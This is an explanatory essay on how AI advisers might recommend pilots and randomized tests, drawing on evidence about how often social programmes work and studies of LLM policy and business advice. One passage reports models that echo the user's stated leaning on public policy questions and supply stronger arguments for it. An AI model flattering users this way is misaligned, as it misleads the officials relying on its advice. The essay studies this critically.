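# How AI advisers should recommend pilots and staged experiments instead of confident prescriptions

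## Pilots, randomized trials and how often new programmes work

An AI adviser is a language model that an official or a firm asks what to do. Many of the questions concern interventions, meaning programmes, rules or other changes that aim to alter what people do or how they fare, such as a campaign against truancy or a new way of setting prices. The adviser can reply with a complete plan, or with a forecast of what the change will achieve and a proposal for testing it. Which reply is more useful depends a good deal on how often new programmes do what their designers hope, and researchers have gathered evidence on that for more than half a century.

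Suppose an official asks whether the city should fund job-search coaching for unemployed residents. One adviser says yes and provides a blueprint with a director, a curriculum, a caseload for each coach and a calendar for opening offices in every district. The adviser doesn't mention a test or the chance that coaching will fail. Another adviser says that coaching probably helps a little and may not help at all. It suggests first offering coaching to a limited number of applicants chosen by lottery, then comparing their employment some months later with that of the applicants who weren't chosen. The city would expand the service only if the gap was large enough to justify the cost, and would decide in advance what result would end the programme.

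A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with not having it. If 70 of 100 tutored pupils pass an exam and 66 of them would have passed anyway, the effect of tutoring is 4 percentage points. Researchers can't observe the same pupils both with and without tutoring, so they use a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the intervention. This makes the groups alike on average, even in things nobody measures, such as motivation, so evaluators can credit later differences to the intervention. But some difference will appear even when the intervention does nothing. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, Megan Stevenson (2023) imagines 200 applicants to a drug-treatment programme, half of whom are admitted by lottery. If the programme is useless, 22 positive drug tests in one group and 24 in the other would not be surprising.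 Evaluators call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

A pilot is a limited first use of an intervention, run to learn whether and how to continue. A pilot without a comparison group shows whether staff can deliver the service, but not what it achieves. A staged rollout expands in steps, each conditional on results from the step before. To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much it normally varies. A gain of 3 points on a test whose scores have an SD of 15 is 0.2 SD. A base rate is how often interventions of a given kind have worked when tested. An adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches results, so that about 80% of the programmes to which it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed.

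### Reforms as tests

The argument for staged advice is much older than AI. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell complained that politicians and officials advocate reforms "as though they were certain to be successful". An administration that has made such a promise will see an honest evaluation as a threat, and will prefer to measure little, or only what it can control. Campbell wanted politicians to commit themselves to the seriousness of the problem and leave the solution open. They would announce Policy A as an experiment, with Policy B ready if there was no significant improvement after five years. The failure of Policy A would then do officials no harm, because their job would be to keep trying until something worked.

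Campbell's main example shows how easily a confident reformer can misread results. Connecticut had a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. But an extreme year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the police do. Campbell looked at a longer series of figures and found that the fall was only trivially larger than three others, two before the crackdown and one after it. After further analysis that Ribicoff had not attempted, he still concluded that the crackdown had done some good.

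The staged reply to the city official uses two of Campbell's practical proposals. Officials could match similar areas in pairs, choose one from each pair for the pilot by public lottery, and keep equally good records on the areas not chosen. They could also randomize the order in which places receive a reform, since it can rarely start everywhere on the same day. The places that start later would then serve as a comparison group until their turn comes.

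Karl Popper had already made a related case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism*. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", small adjustments whose results reformers can check against their expectations. When reformers redesign a whole society at once, so much changes that nobody can tell which measure caused which result.

Campbell later outlined an "experimenting society". AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society* quotes his complaint that economists and decision theorists "trustingly extrapolate from past science and conjecture" and then fail to learn from the decisions governments carry out. A language model that recommends a detailed plan but never receives the results has much the same problem.

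### How often tested programmes succeed

The most quoted answer is the "iron law of evaluation", which the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed in 1987. It holds that the expected measured net effect of any large social programme is zero. Rossi, as quoted by Straight Talk on Evidence, said the law arose from experience with evaluations, so it isn't based on a defined sample. *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* calls Rossi's laws an informal and humorous overstatement. Randall Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, also thinks the iron law is somewhat overstated, but agrees that failures far outnumber successes and that favourable effects are rarely sizeable.

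Counts of trial results point the same way, though each defines success differently. In Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail*, the economist Jeffrey Liebman recalls a review by Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill of the ten most recent randomized trials of large federal social programmes in the United States. Nine found weak or no positive effects, and one found effects that the reviewers called meaningful but modest. Ten trials is a small sample, but education offers a much larger one. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analyses 141 trials that two large funders in Britain and the United States commissioned, involving more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations (SD), or less than one point on a test with an SD of 15. The typical trial left a range of uncertainty about 0.30 SD wide, so many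 could not distinguish a useful gain from none.

Governments have also set up "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as reminders or simpler letters. *RCTs to Scale* (Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) compared 126 trials from two of the largest American units, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. In the journal trials, the share of people who did the desired thing, such as signing up for a benefit, rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average rise was 1.4 points in the nudge units, where the researchers had every trial, including the disappointing ones.

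DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of that gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. A small trial produces a significant result only when its estimate happens to be large, and journals prefer significant results. Stevenson cites an estimate by Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy that, in the replication data they studied, significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct*, a participant in a recent effort to replicate hundreds of social science papers suggests halving published effects as a rule of thumb. Halving the 8.7-percentage-point average from published nudge studies would still have left an estimate that was far too high, and an AI adviser that knows nudges mainly from journal articles has learned from those inflated results.

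Firms with large websites can test changes on huge numbers of users and see the results without relying on journals. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tests prove effective, a third make no difference and a third do harm. At Google and Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments give positive results. The rate may be lower there because engineers have already tuned the search engines for years. The people who proposed these changes knew the products well and presumably expected their ideas to work.

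### How well people forecast the results

A low success rate would matter less if experts could tell beforehand which programmes would work. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the findings of studies. Between 2020 and 2024, more than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and results exist for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast for a project was still quite predictive of its actual effect. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the study's field brought no advantage. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so a confident tone, at least in a human expert, is if anything a reason for less trust.

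In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Dillon Bowen (2022) compared expert forecasts with a crude rule that interventions have no effect. In one case, 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies forecast how much 53 different nudges would raise gym attendance. They expected the average nudge to add 2.5 visits a week, but the trial found about one extra visit every six weeks. For a random 14 of the nudge-unit trials, experts forecast an average gain of 4.98 points, but the measured gain was 1.61. Even forecasters who had run more than five such trials overestimated the gain by 2.2 points. The no-effect rule predicted the results better than the experts in both cases, and also for text messages encouraging flu vaccination.

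Bowen's scoring method largely explains why the result seems to conflict with evidence that the average forecast is informative. Bowen scored forecasts by squared error, which combines error from shared optimism with error from scatter. For the gym forecasts, the average overestimate of 2.32 visits, squared, makes up about nine-tenths of the total error. For the nudge-unit forecasts, shared optimism accounts for only about a fifth. The rest is scatter, much of which disappears when many forecasts are averaged. The averaged forecast is useful for ranking proposals but still too high, so DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people with a good record. Forecasting "no effect" for every programme scores well but doesn't help anyone choose between two programmes.

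Experts also tend to stay optimistic after disappointing evidence. Mats Ahrenshop and three colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?*, asked doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast the outcome of a field trial. They told a randomly chosen group that a pilot had already found no effect. This did not change the forecasts, and self-declared experts in the area resisted the information most. A pilot is of little use if the adviser, human or AI, would give the same advice after it failed.

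### Stevenson's argument and the replies

The most active dispute over what these failures mean has been about criminal justice. Stevenson starts with a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. It covered 122 randomized trials from the previous fifty years, each with at least 100 participants and a measure of offending. The programmes ranged from counselling and job training to boot camps. Only 29 of the trials (24%) had a statistically significant effect in the desired direction, while 77 (63%) had an estimate in that direction, whether or not it was significant. Stevenson calls the 63% figure only slightly better than a coin flip.

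That slightly underrates the programmes. If none of them had any effect, chance would have produced about three significant successes, and a count as high as 77 out of 122 would occur roughly once in 400 tries. Some of the programmes surely had effects. How many is unclear, because researchers often don't write up failed trials, which inflates both counts.

Attempts to replicate successful trials strengthen Stevenson's case. A trial in Minneapolis found that arresting people accused of domestic violence led to fewer repeat incidents, and states across the country used it to support mandatory arrest laws. The National Institute of Justice then funded six more trials, and only one found a significant benefit. A probation scheme in Hawaii called HOPE, which punished every violation immediately with a short jail stay, cut drug use sharply in its first trial. Within a few years, jurisdictions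 had adopted the approach at least 160 times, but trials at five further sites found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. City-run summer jobs for teenagers are one of Stevenson's few exceptions. Several trials have found that they reduce contact with the criminal justice system, though not that they raise later wages or improve schooling.

Stevenson's explanation is that social life is hard to engineer in this way. An intervention may change something for a while, but the rest of a person's circumstances tend to pull them back to the path they were on. Small pushes seldom have large and lasting effects, and what works in one town may depend on local conditions. Stevenson (2024), in *What Randomized Controlled Trials Teach Us*, extends the claim to social programmes in general, although the detailed evidence in the earlier article comes mostly from criminal justice. She concludes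 that a government cannot pilot a systemic reform before scaling it up, which is a problem for anyone who recommends pilots, and that forecasts of such a reform's effect therefore rest on contested theory.

Conversable Economist's *Pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) recounts that the online magazine Vital City asked a dozen or so social scientists to respond, and that several accepted the facts but disputed their meaning. Sherry Glied, in Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, points out that most new ideas fail in every field. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate in preclinical trials win approval. Social problems are also very old, and earlier generations have already adopted most of the remedies that plainly work. On this view, the remaining remedies have modest effects, which trials are bad at detecting. Researchers needed samples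 of over 4 million and nearly 9 million people to establish that health insurance reduces deaths.

Aaron Chalfin, in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, objects to Stevenson's standard of success. He argues that a 5% or 10% reduction in a serious problem is worth having, and he thinks Stevenson plays down the trials in which street lighting or extra policing of crime "hot spots" achieved this. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig, in Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO*, argue that bold, broad reforms usually have no evidence behind them and are expensive when they fail. The American government spent billions on high-rise public housing and, a few decades later, billions more on tearing it down. Cook and Ludwig see nothing embarrassing in a programme that works in one place and disappoints in another, and a city can use what it learns from such a result. Mexico's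 payments to mothers whose children attended school and had regular health care did well in a randomized trial, while a New York version had patchier results, perhaps because New Yorkers already used schools and preventive care at high rates.

Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects more directly that Stevenson relies almost entirely on a 2006 survey, while newsletters from 2022 and 2023 list dozens of newer trials with positive results. But a list of successes cannot give a success rate without the failures from the same years. The essay is more convincing when it credits discouraging trials with helping to end bad programmes such as Scared Straight, which took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. A later meta-analysis found that the programme increased delinquency.

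Stevenson seems right about how often programmes have lasting success, and her critics seem right that small gains count. An adviser would act similarly on either view. If results often fail to hold in new places, a success in Hawaii is a poor reason to recommend a full plan to another city. A trial in that city would be more informative, though the effect might still shrink when the programme grows. If the gains are usually small, the adviser should say so and should not expect a tiny pilot to detect them.

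### What a low base rate implies for one proposal

An adviser that knows only what type of programme the city is considering should start from how well programmes of that type have worked. The trials closest to job-search coaching in Stevenson's account are discouraging. Four transitional jobs programmes for people leaving prison did not increase regular employment. Of eight programmes for "hard to employ" people, one had lasting effects on employment. The national trial of Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people, found higher earnings for several years, but the gains then faded. None of these programmes is quite coaching, and most of the participants faced worse obstacles than the average unemployed resident, so the adviser has grounds to put the chance of success above one in eight, but hardly close to certainty.

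The base rate also depends on which outcome is measured and when it is measured. An official who wants people in work this winter faces different odds from one who wants them in better careers in five years. Subsidized jobs raise employment almost mechanically while the subsidy lasts, and researchers rarely run trials to prove it because they test what is in doubt. Another of Rossi's laws is that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. To the extent that it holds, the trial record understates how often sensible measures work.

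Nor is the share of trials that succeed the same thing as the share of programmes that work. A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is there. Suppose a fraction *p* of programmes have a useful effect and the rest have none. With the usual threshold for significance, a useless programme still has a 2.5% chance of looking like a success, so the share of successful trials will be

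*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × 0.025.

Setting this equal to the 24% in the crime trials gives an estimate of the share of programmes that worked. It is a little over a quarter if the trials had 80% power, the usual standard, and more than half if they had only 40%. Stevenson uses the 40% figure to show, correctly, that the programmes cannot all have worked, but the result is also consistent with many programmes having helped in trials too small to show it. Dividing programmes into working and useless is itself crude. As *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* observes, effects are rarely exactly zero, and an adviser does better to ask how large an effect is likely to be than whether it exists.

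Some kinds of intervention have a good record, and an adviser should count that record in favour of a new proposal of the same kind. In *problem-oriented policing*, for example, officers analyse a specific local problem and fit a response to it. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, a systematic review, found 33.8% less crime and disorder in treated areas than in comparison areas. The reviewers say this figure is probably too high, because the effects were smaller in the randomized trials and after a correction for publication bias, though still meaningful.

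Low odds are also not a reason to give up on the problem. Liebman thinks it can be worth fifty tries to find one programme that works and can spread, because the benefits of a real solution are so large. In Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026), the economist Jennifer Doleac similarly argues for trying many things and expecting most of the good ideas to fail. The city's existing service for unemployed residents deserves the same suspicion, since most likely nobody has tested that either.

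## How AI models advise officials and firms now

Civil servants already use language models for policy work. In Britain, for example, the government built Redbox, a tool that lets staff upload documents and question a model about them. In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reported more than 1,000 users across the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's own record of the tool, *Redbox*, lists decision-making and policy development among the tasks it helps with. Officials use such tools to summarise evidence and, increasingly, to suggest an intervention that would achieve a given goal. Ministers can question a model too, and the institute worries that some will pick up superficial talking points and become attached to them.

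The trade department tried its own version from December 2024 to March 2025. The official evaluation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), covers the tool's benefits and problems and staff attitudes. The department now also has more specialised tools, and Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes one that checks submissions to ministers. Over nearly the same months, 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The department's report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), looked at task efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work. But faster work and higher job satisfaction do not necessarily make the policy in a submission more likely to succeed.

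AI advice should be compared with what governments produce without it. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who has worked in the British government, recalls watching four men in Downing Street make policy overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. Gilbert's example of what can go wrong is a £3.7 billion probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid 21 private companies partly by results, but reoffending figures took two years to arrive and could not show which company had made a difference. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, while the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

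### The same strategy for every firm

Managers and consultants also increasingly ask models for strategic advice, according to Natalia Levina of New York University in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. Levina, Romasanta and Thomas published the study in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. "Trendslop" is their word for advice that follows business fashion instead of the facts of the case.

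Sasha Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes a study in which researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked each model to choose between two responses to a business problem, such as favouring long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to automate jobs or to augment the people who do them. The researchers reasoned that the models' choices would vary if they were responding to the details of each situation. Instead, the models usually clustered around the same strategy, and in many cases they kept to it when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, which summarises the study, says that detailed company descriptions reduced the biases only modestly.

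Giving every firm the same answer can be reasonable. If augmentation beats automation at most companies, an adviser that knows little about a particular company should usually recommend augmentation. Simulated choices have no business results attached, so they can't show how often the popular strategy was the worse one. But they do show that managers shouldn't assume the details about their firm in a reply affected the recommendation.

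A forced choice between two strategies also can't reveal whether a model would have proposed a test. If a model's best advice were to automate one warehouse, augment the staff at another, and compare costs and errors after six months, the format would have no option for it. ChatGPT sometimes refused to choose and recommended both strategies, but the researchers criticise such answers too. The Duisburg-Essen summary tells executives to treat a mixed strategy as a warning sign and to analyse the risks and benefits of each option separately.

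That is good advice when "do both" means splitting the budget with no plan for choosing between the strategies. The two-warehouse test also tries both, but it has an end date, and the manager knows beforehand which figures to use to choose between them. If a study scores every mixed answer as evasion, a model would lose marks for proposing this test.

Models also favour popular answers for reasons other than business fashion. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they often put AI at the top of the list when users ask what to study or invest in. A Canadian study seems at first to conflict with this finding. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes nearly 55,000 prompts to 11 models about choices that affect the climate, from cars and home heating to public policy. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said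 yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new.

Models favour fashionable strategies and existing policies, possibly because they choose what is most common in their training text. Given the base rates, their caution about new policies is quite reasonable, but their readiness to approve existing ones is harder to defend.

### A trial with Kenyan businesses

Nicholas Otis and four colleagues ran a randomized trial in Kenya from May to November 2023 to learn what happens when people act on AI advice. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half received a GPT-4-based WhatsApp assistant designed for Kenyan entrepreneurs. The others received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, so the trial compared AI advice with written guidance rather than with no guidance. The researchers'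 article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of the participants had never used a generative AI tool.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in which an AI assistant had no detectable average effect on businesses' revenues and profits. But the effect depended on how well each business had been doing beforehand. The assistant made low performers do nearly 10% worse, while high performers may have done over 15% better with it. The effect on low performers was more than 0.20 standard deviations below the effect on high performers.

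Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the researchers looked at what the owners did with it. Columbia Business School, where co-author David Holtz teaches, says that low performers were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. These changes could raise costs or reduce revenue without addressing what was wrong with the business. High performers tended to follow suggestions that fitted their circumstances. This explanation is less certain than the main result because access to the assistant was randomly assigned, but owners chose which advice to follow. Struggling shops may also have had fewer good options.

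If the explanation is right, an owner given a list of plausible ideas still has to do the hardest part, telling the good ones from the bad. An adviser could help by proposing a small test with each idea. For example, a shopkeeper can lower the price of one product for two weeks and see whether profit rises, so a bad idea would cost two weeks' profit on that product. Nobody has shown that struggling owners would run such tests or read them correctly, though Holtz mentions some evidence that adding human coaches helps.

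GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and current models can probably tailor their advice better, but that may not be enough to help the low performers, since similar advice seems to have helped one group and hurt the other. Newer trials are under way. Cirera et al. (2026) plan a final survey in 2027 for *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*. Their intervention includes comparisons with other firms in the same industry, which they hope will reduce owners' overconfidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial in Kampala of a language model that mentors entrepreneurs. The trial has no published results yet.

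### Budgets and written recommendations

No comparable trial has followed governments that took a model's advice, so the evidence on public policy consists of what models write. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each model produced six budgets per country, or 48 in all. On average, they gave pensions 15.3% of the money in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, while European governments spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on pensions. Housing got about four times its real share and employment about twice. The prompts described quite different problems in the two countries, but only Claude's budgets differed substantially between them.

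Part of the pension gap comes from how the study makes the comparison. The real shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to nearly the whole budget, but the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment. Even if those three areas took a third of the money, dividing the rest in the usual proportions would give pensions about 28%, nearly twice what the models gave. Actual spending also isn't necessarily the right answer. The prompts mentioned housing problems in both countries, and spending more on housing is a sensible response.

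A government that adopted the models' average budget would have to cut pensions drastically, and people who have already retired can't easily make up the loss. A human adviser would presumably ask how fast the money could move and what would happen to pensioners in the meantime. The researchers' prompt partly explains why the models gave a complete budget instead. It asked for a percentage for every category and a justification of one or two sentences, which left hardly any room to propose stages or express doubts.

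Tests of written recommendations have a similar problem. For *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), Edwards, Edwards and colleagues collected 110 reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children, which contained nearly 500 human-written recommendations. They gave three models the evidence from the reports, asked for recommendations, and measured how closely these resembled the human ones. Experts also rated a sample. One of the two prompts told the model to leave out context and rationale, so a model that followed it couldn't have explained any doubts.

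The human recommendations are also a questionable standard for scoring models. One calls for a seven-minute briefing and tips for practitioners on how to act on "gut feelings". A model that proposed the same briefing would score well whether or not it would protect children.

Other researchers have relied on human judgement instead of a reference answer. For *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), three experts ranked recommendations on China's social security without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a model drafted a strategy against violent crime and revised it to satisfy simulated stakeholders. The draft was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the reply to a plain request. RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. A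 busy official may take the extra detail as a sign that somebody has checked whether the strategy works.

### Four different faults

Complaints about AI advice often confuse four faults: too much confidence, generic content, neglect of local context, and hedging that gives no guidance. Each needs a different remedy. The city considering job-search coaching could get advice with any of these faults.

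An overconfident reply recommends coaching without mentioning that it may fail. A strong argument doesn't make the advice reliable. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, and all six could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked to. The researchers then asked for advice while mentioning which side they leaned towards. On the 50 public policy questions, three of the models largely followed that lean. Such a model would give an official who already likes coaching the same opinion back, with better arguments. Models can also misjudge facts. In preliminary tests for RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, models sorted policy claims into six categories of truthfulness and were right only 48% to 54% of the time.

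Generic advice, such as hiring coaches, holding CV workshops and building partnerships with employers, would suit any city equally well. It isn't necessarily wrong, and a modest reply can be as generic as a confident one. An official can check whether advice is generic by changing the facts in the question and seeing whether the advice changes.

Advice can also be specific but wrong about local circumstances. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Lucau and Voicu asked six models to reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on standard legislation, such as bills that put European Union directives into national law. For proposals that arose from particular political circumstances, they produced plausible reasons with no basis in fact. *Street-Level AI* (2025) similarly found that when models ranked homeless people for services,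 the rankings were inconsistent and poorly predicted whom caseworkers had helped.

Much of what matters locally is not written down. The Institute for Government gives the example of hospital reform, where an adviser needs to know which parts of the system people are gaming and how staff will respond to a change. In the coaching case, the job centre may already offer something similar under another name. A model could ask about that before it recommends anything. A local pilot would also reveal such facts, but it would cost more.

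Other models fail in the opposite way, by hedging. Two of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse seems to have been mostly withholding its opinions, while Sonnet seems to have had few strong ones. Declining to take sides can be right when a question depends on values, as many of these did. But whether coaching helps people find work is largely a factual question, and a balanced list of considerations brings an official no closer to a decision.

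An unsure adviser can still be useful if it gives the official a next step, such as the coaching lottery. Training a model only to sound less certain could replace overconfidence with hedging. Training it to suggest a pilot every time would produce another kind of generic advice, which would be bad when the evidence is already strong or the city can't wait.

### How to count proposals to test

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often models propose a pilot or an evaluation without being asked. A simple audit could supply one by copying the design of *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which examined which mental health interventions models recommend. Its researchers combined 19 case descriptions with three standpoints and five ways of asking to make 285 prompts. They sent each prompt three times to 41 models, about 35,000 requests in total, and a judge recorded every intervention named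 in the replies and the model's stance towards it. In a separate part of the study, the researchers had models score every option on a list, because a model may name a treatment often simply due to how common it is in the training data.

An audit of policy advice could start with 100 real decisions by cities and firms, written up with the facts that the decision-maker had at the time. Some should be cases in which a pilot would be a mistake, so that a model can't do well by always proposing one. The prompts would ask what to do, whether to adopt a particular programme, or how to carry it out, and would never mention tests or uncertainty. People who don't know which model wrote a reply would then record whether it

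- recommends a definite next step
- limits the first use of the intervention
- includes a comparison group
- names an outcome, a date and a result that would end the programme
- gives a chance of failure.

Saying "consider piloting" in the ninth step of a twelve-step plan is very different from advising a trial before deciding, so the two should be counted separately. A second round could change one fact in each case. The advice should change if a similar programme failed in the next town, but not if only the city's name is different. The models would also score a list of options that includes a pilot, which would show whether a model that never mentions testing still rates it highly.

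If a model proposed a test in 30% of 100 decisions, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. Asking about more decisions would narrow it faster than repeating the same questions, since a model's replies to one question tend to be alike. The auditors should also put some of the cases to civil servants and consultants. If Gilbert's account of Downing Street is typical, they may rarely propose tests either.

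## Forecasting an intervention's effect before recommending it

An adviser needs a rough forecast of the size of an intervention's effect, as well as its direction, before it can say whether the intervention deserves adoption, a trial or neither. Take the city that is considering job-search coaching. It would coach 20,000 jobseekers a year at £300 each, or £6 million in total. Without coaching, 40% of these people are in work a year later. The city values each extra person in work at £10,000, so coaching breaks even if it raises employment by 3 percentage points (£300 ÷ £10,000), or 600 people a year. If coaching raised employment by 2 points, 400 more people would be in work, but the programme would cost £2 million more than the city thinks that gain is worth.

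### From a request to a forecast

"Will coaching work?" is too vague to forecast, because almost any result could count as a yes. Before looking at evidence, the adviser should specify the population, outcome, date and comparison, since each can change the answer.

The population should include everyone the city spends the £300 on. Suppose coaching raises employment by 5 points among people who finish the course, but only 60% finish and the rest gain nothing. The effect across everyone the city pays for is then 3 points, just enough to cover the cost. The date matters because coaching may only help people find jobs sooner. It could produce a large gain after three months and none after a year, when people without coaching have caught up. The comparison is with the help jobseekers get now, and they usually get some.

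For the city, the adviser should forecast by how many percentage points coaching will raise the share of these jobseekers in paid work 12 months later, compared with the existing service. If the official hasn't said which jobseekers or which date, the adviser should ask.

The next step is to choose a reference class, a set of past trials similar enough to the proposal to guide the forecast. "One-to-one coaching in mid-sized British cities" might contain only two trials. "Employment programmes" contains far more, but it mixes coaching with subsidized jobs and long training courses. A reasonable compromise would be all randomized trials of job-search help that measured employment about a year later. The adviser should choose the class before reading the results and include trials that found no effect. Otherwise it could pick a class that gives the answer the official wants.

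A common way to combine the trials is a random-effects model, which splits each result into parts:

reported effect = true effect in that place + sampling error

true effect in that place = average for the class + known differences in setting + unexplained local difference

Statisticians write τ (tau) for the standard deviation of the unexplained local differences. Even if past trials gave the adviser the exact average for the class, its forecast for a new city would still have a standard deviation of τ, because nobody knows beforehand whether coaching will work better or worse than average there.

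The adviser then corrects the average for publication bias. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large replication project with similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. This makes halving published effects, the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, a sensible starting point. It doesn't prove that the average published effect is twice the true size, since a finding that fails a retest may still be partly true, and one that passes may show a smaller effect than before. If the class includes every registered trial, published or not, the correction should be smaller.

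The adviser should next adjust for differences in setting. It should lower its forecast if the city's existing service is already good, or if the past trials relied on a few outstanding coaches and the city would have to hire hundreds. These adjustments are worth making, but they usually leave most of the uncertainty. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that in an earlier collection of development programmes, the most useful fact about a study typically reduced τ² by only about 10%.

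Finally, the adviser writes down a distribution for the effect. Suppose the published trials of job-search help show an average gain of 5 points, which the adviser halves to 2.5. Suppose also that τ is 2.5 points and that uncertainty about the corrected average has a standard deviation of 1.7. The variances of independent uncertainties add, so the total standard deviation is √(2.5² + 1.7²), or about 3 points. These inputs are only illustrative, but from here on the forecast for the city is that the true effect of coaching has a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 3.

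If the adviser reported only the 2.5, the city would reject coaching for falling short of 3. The distribution, however, gives coaching somewhat less than an even chance of paying for itself and about a one-in-five chance of lowering employment.

This forecast is for the true effect, but a trial's result also includes sampling error. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the adviser's forecast of the trial's result should have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 points. An adviser that leaves out sampling error will look overconfident when the results come in, even if it judged the programme well.

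### Direct forecasts by current models

A language model can also read a description of a programme and forecast its effect in a single step. To test this, Vivalt used public plans that economists had filed before their results were known, mostly in the American Economic Association's trial registry. One model turned the plans into precise questions, much like the one about coaching, and another checked them. Neither saw the results. Six models then forecast the answers without web access. They gave a mean and several percentiles for each effect, and were prompted to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect itself.

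All the results came out in 2026, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May.

Half of Astra's forecasts came within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. The average miss was larger, at 0.098 SD, because some forecasts were far off. Its mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, was 0.021. Always predicting zero would have given 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. The model was therefore clearly more accurate than the "no effect" rule, which had been more accurate than Bowen's human experts. However, the studies were different, and Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same results.

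Part of Astra's error comes from noise in the trials. On the questions for which Vivalt could estimate that noise, removing it cut Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

Astra also overstated the differences between effects only slightly. When its forecast for one effect was 1 SD higher than for another, the reported effect was on average 0.86 SD higher. An adviser that halves published results to correct for publication bias shouldn't automatically halve a model's direct forecast, because a model this good seems to have made most of that correction already.

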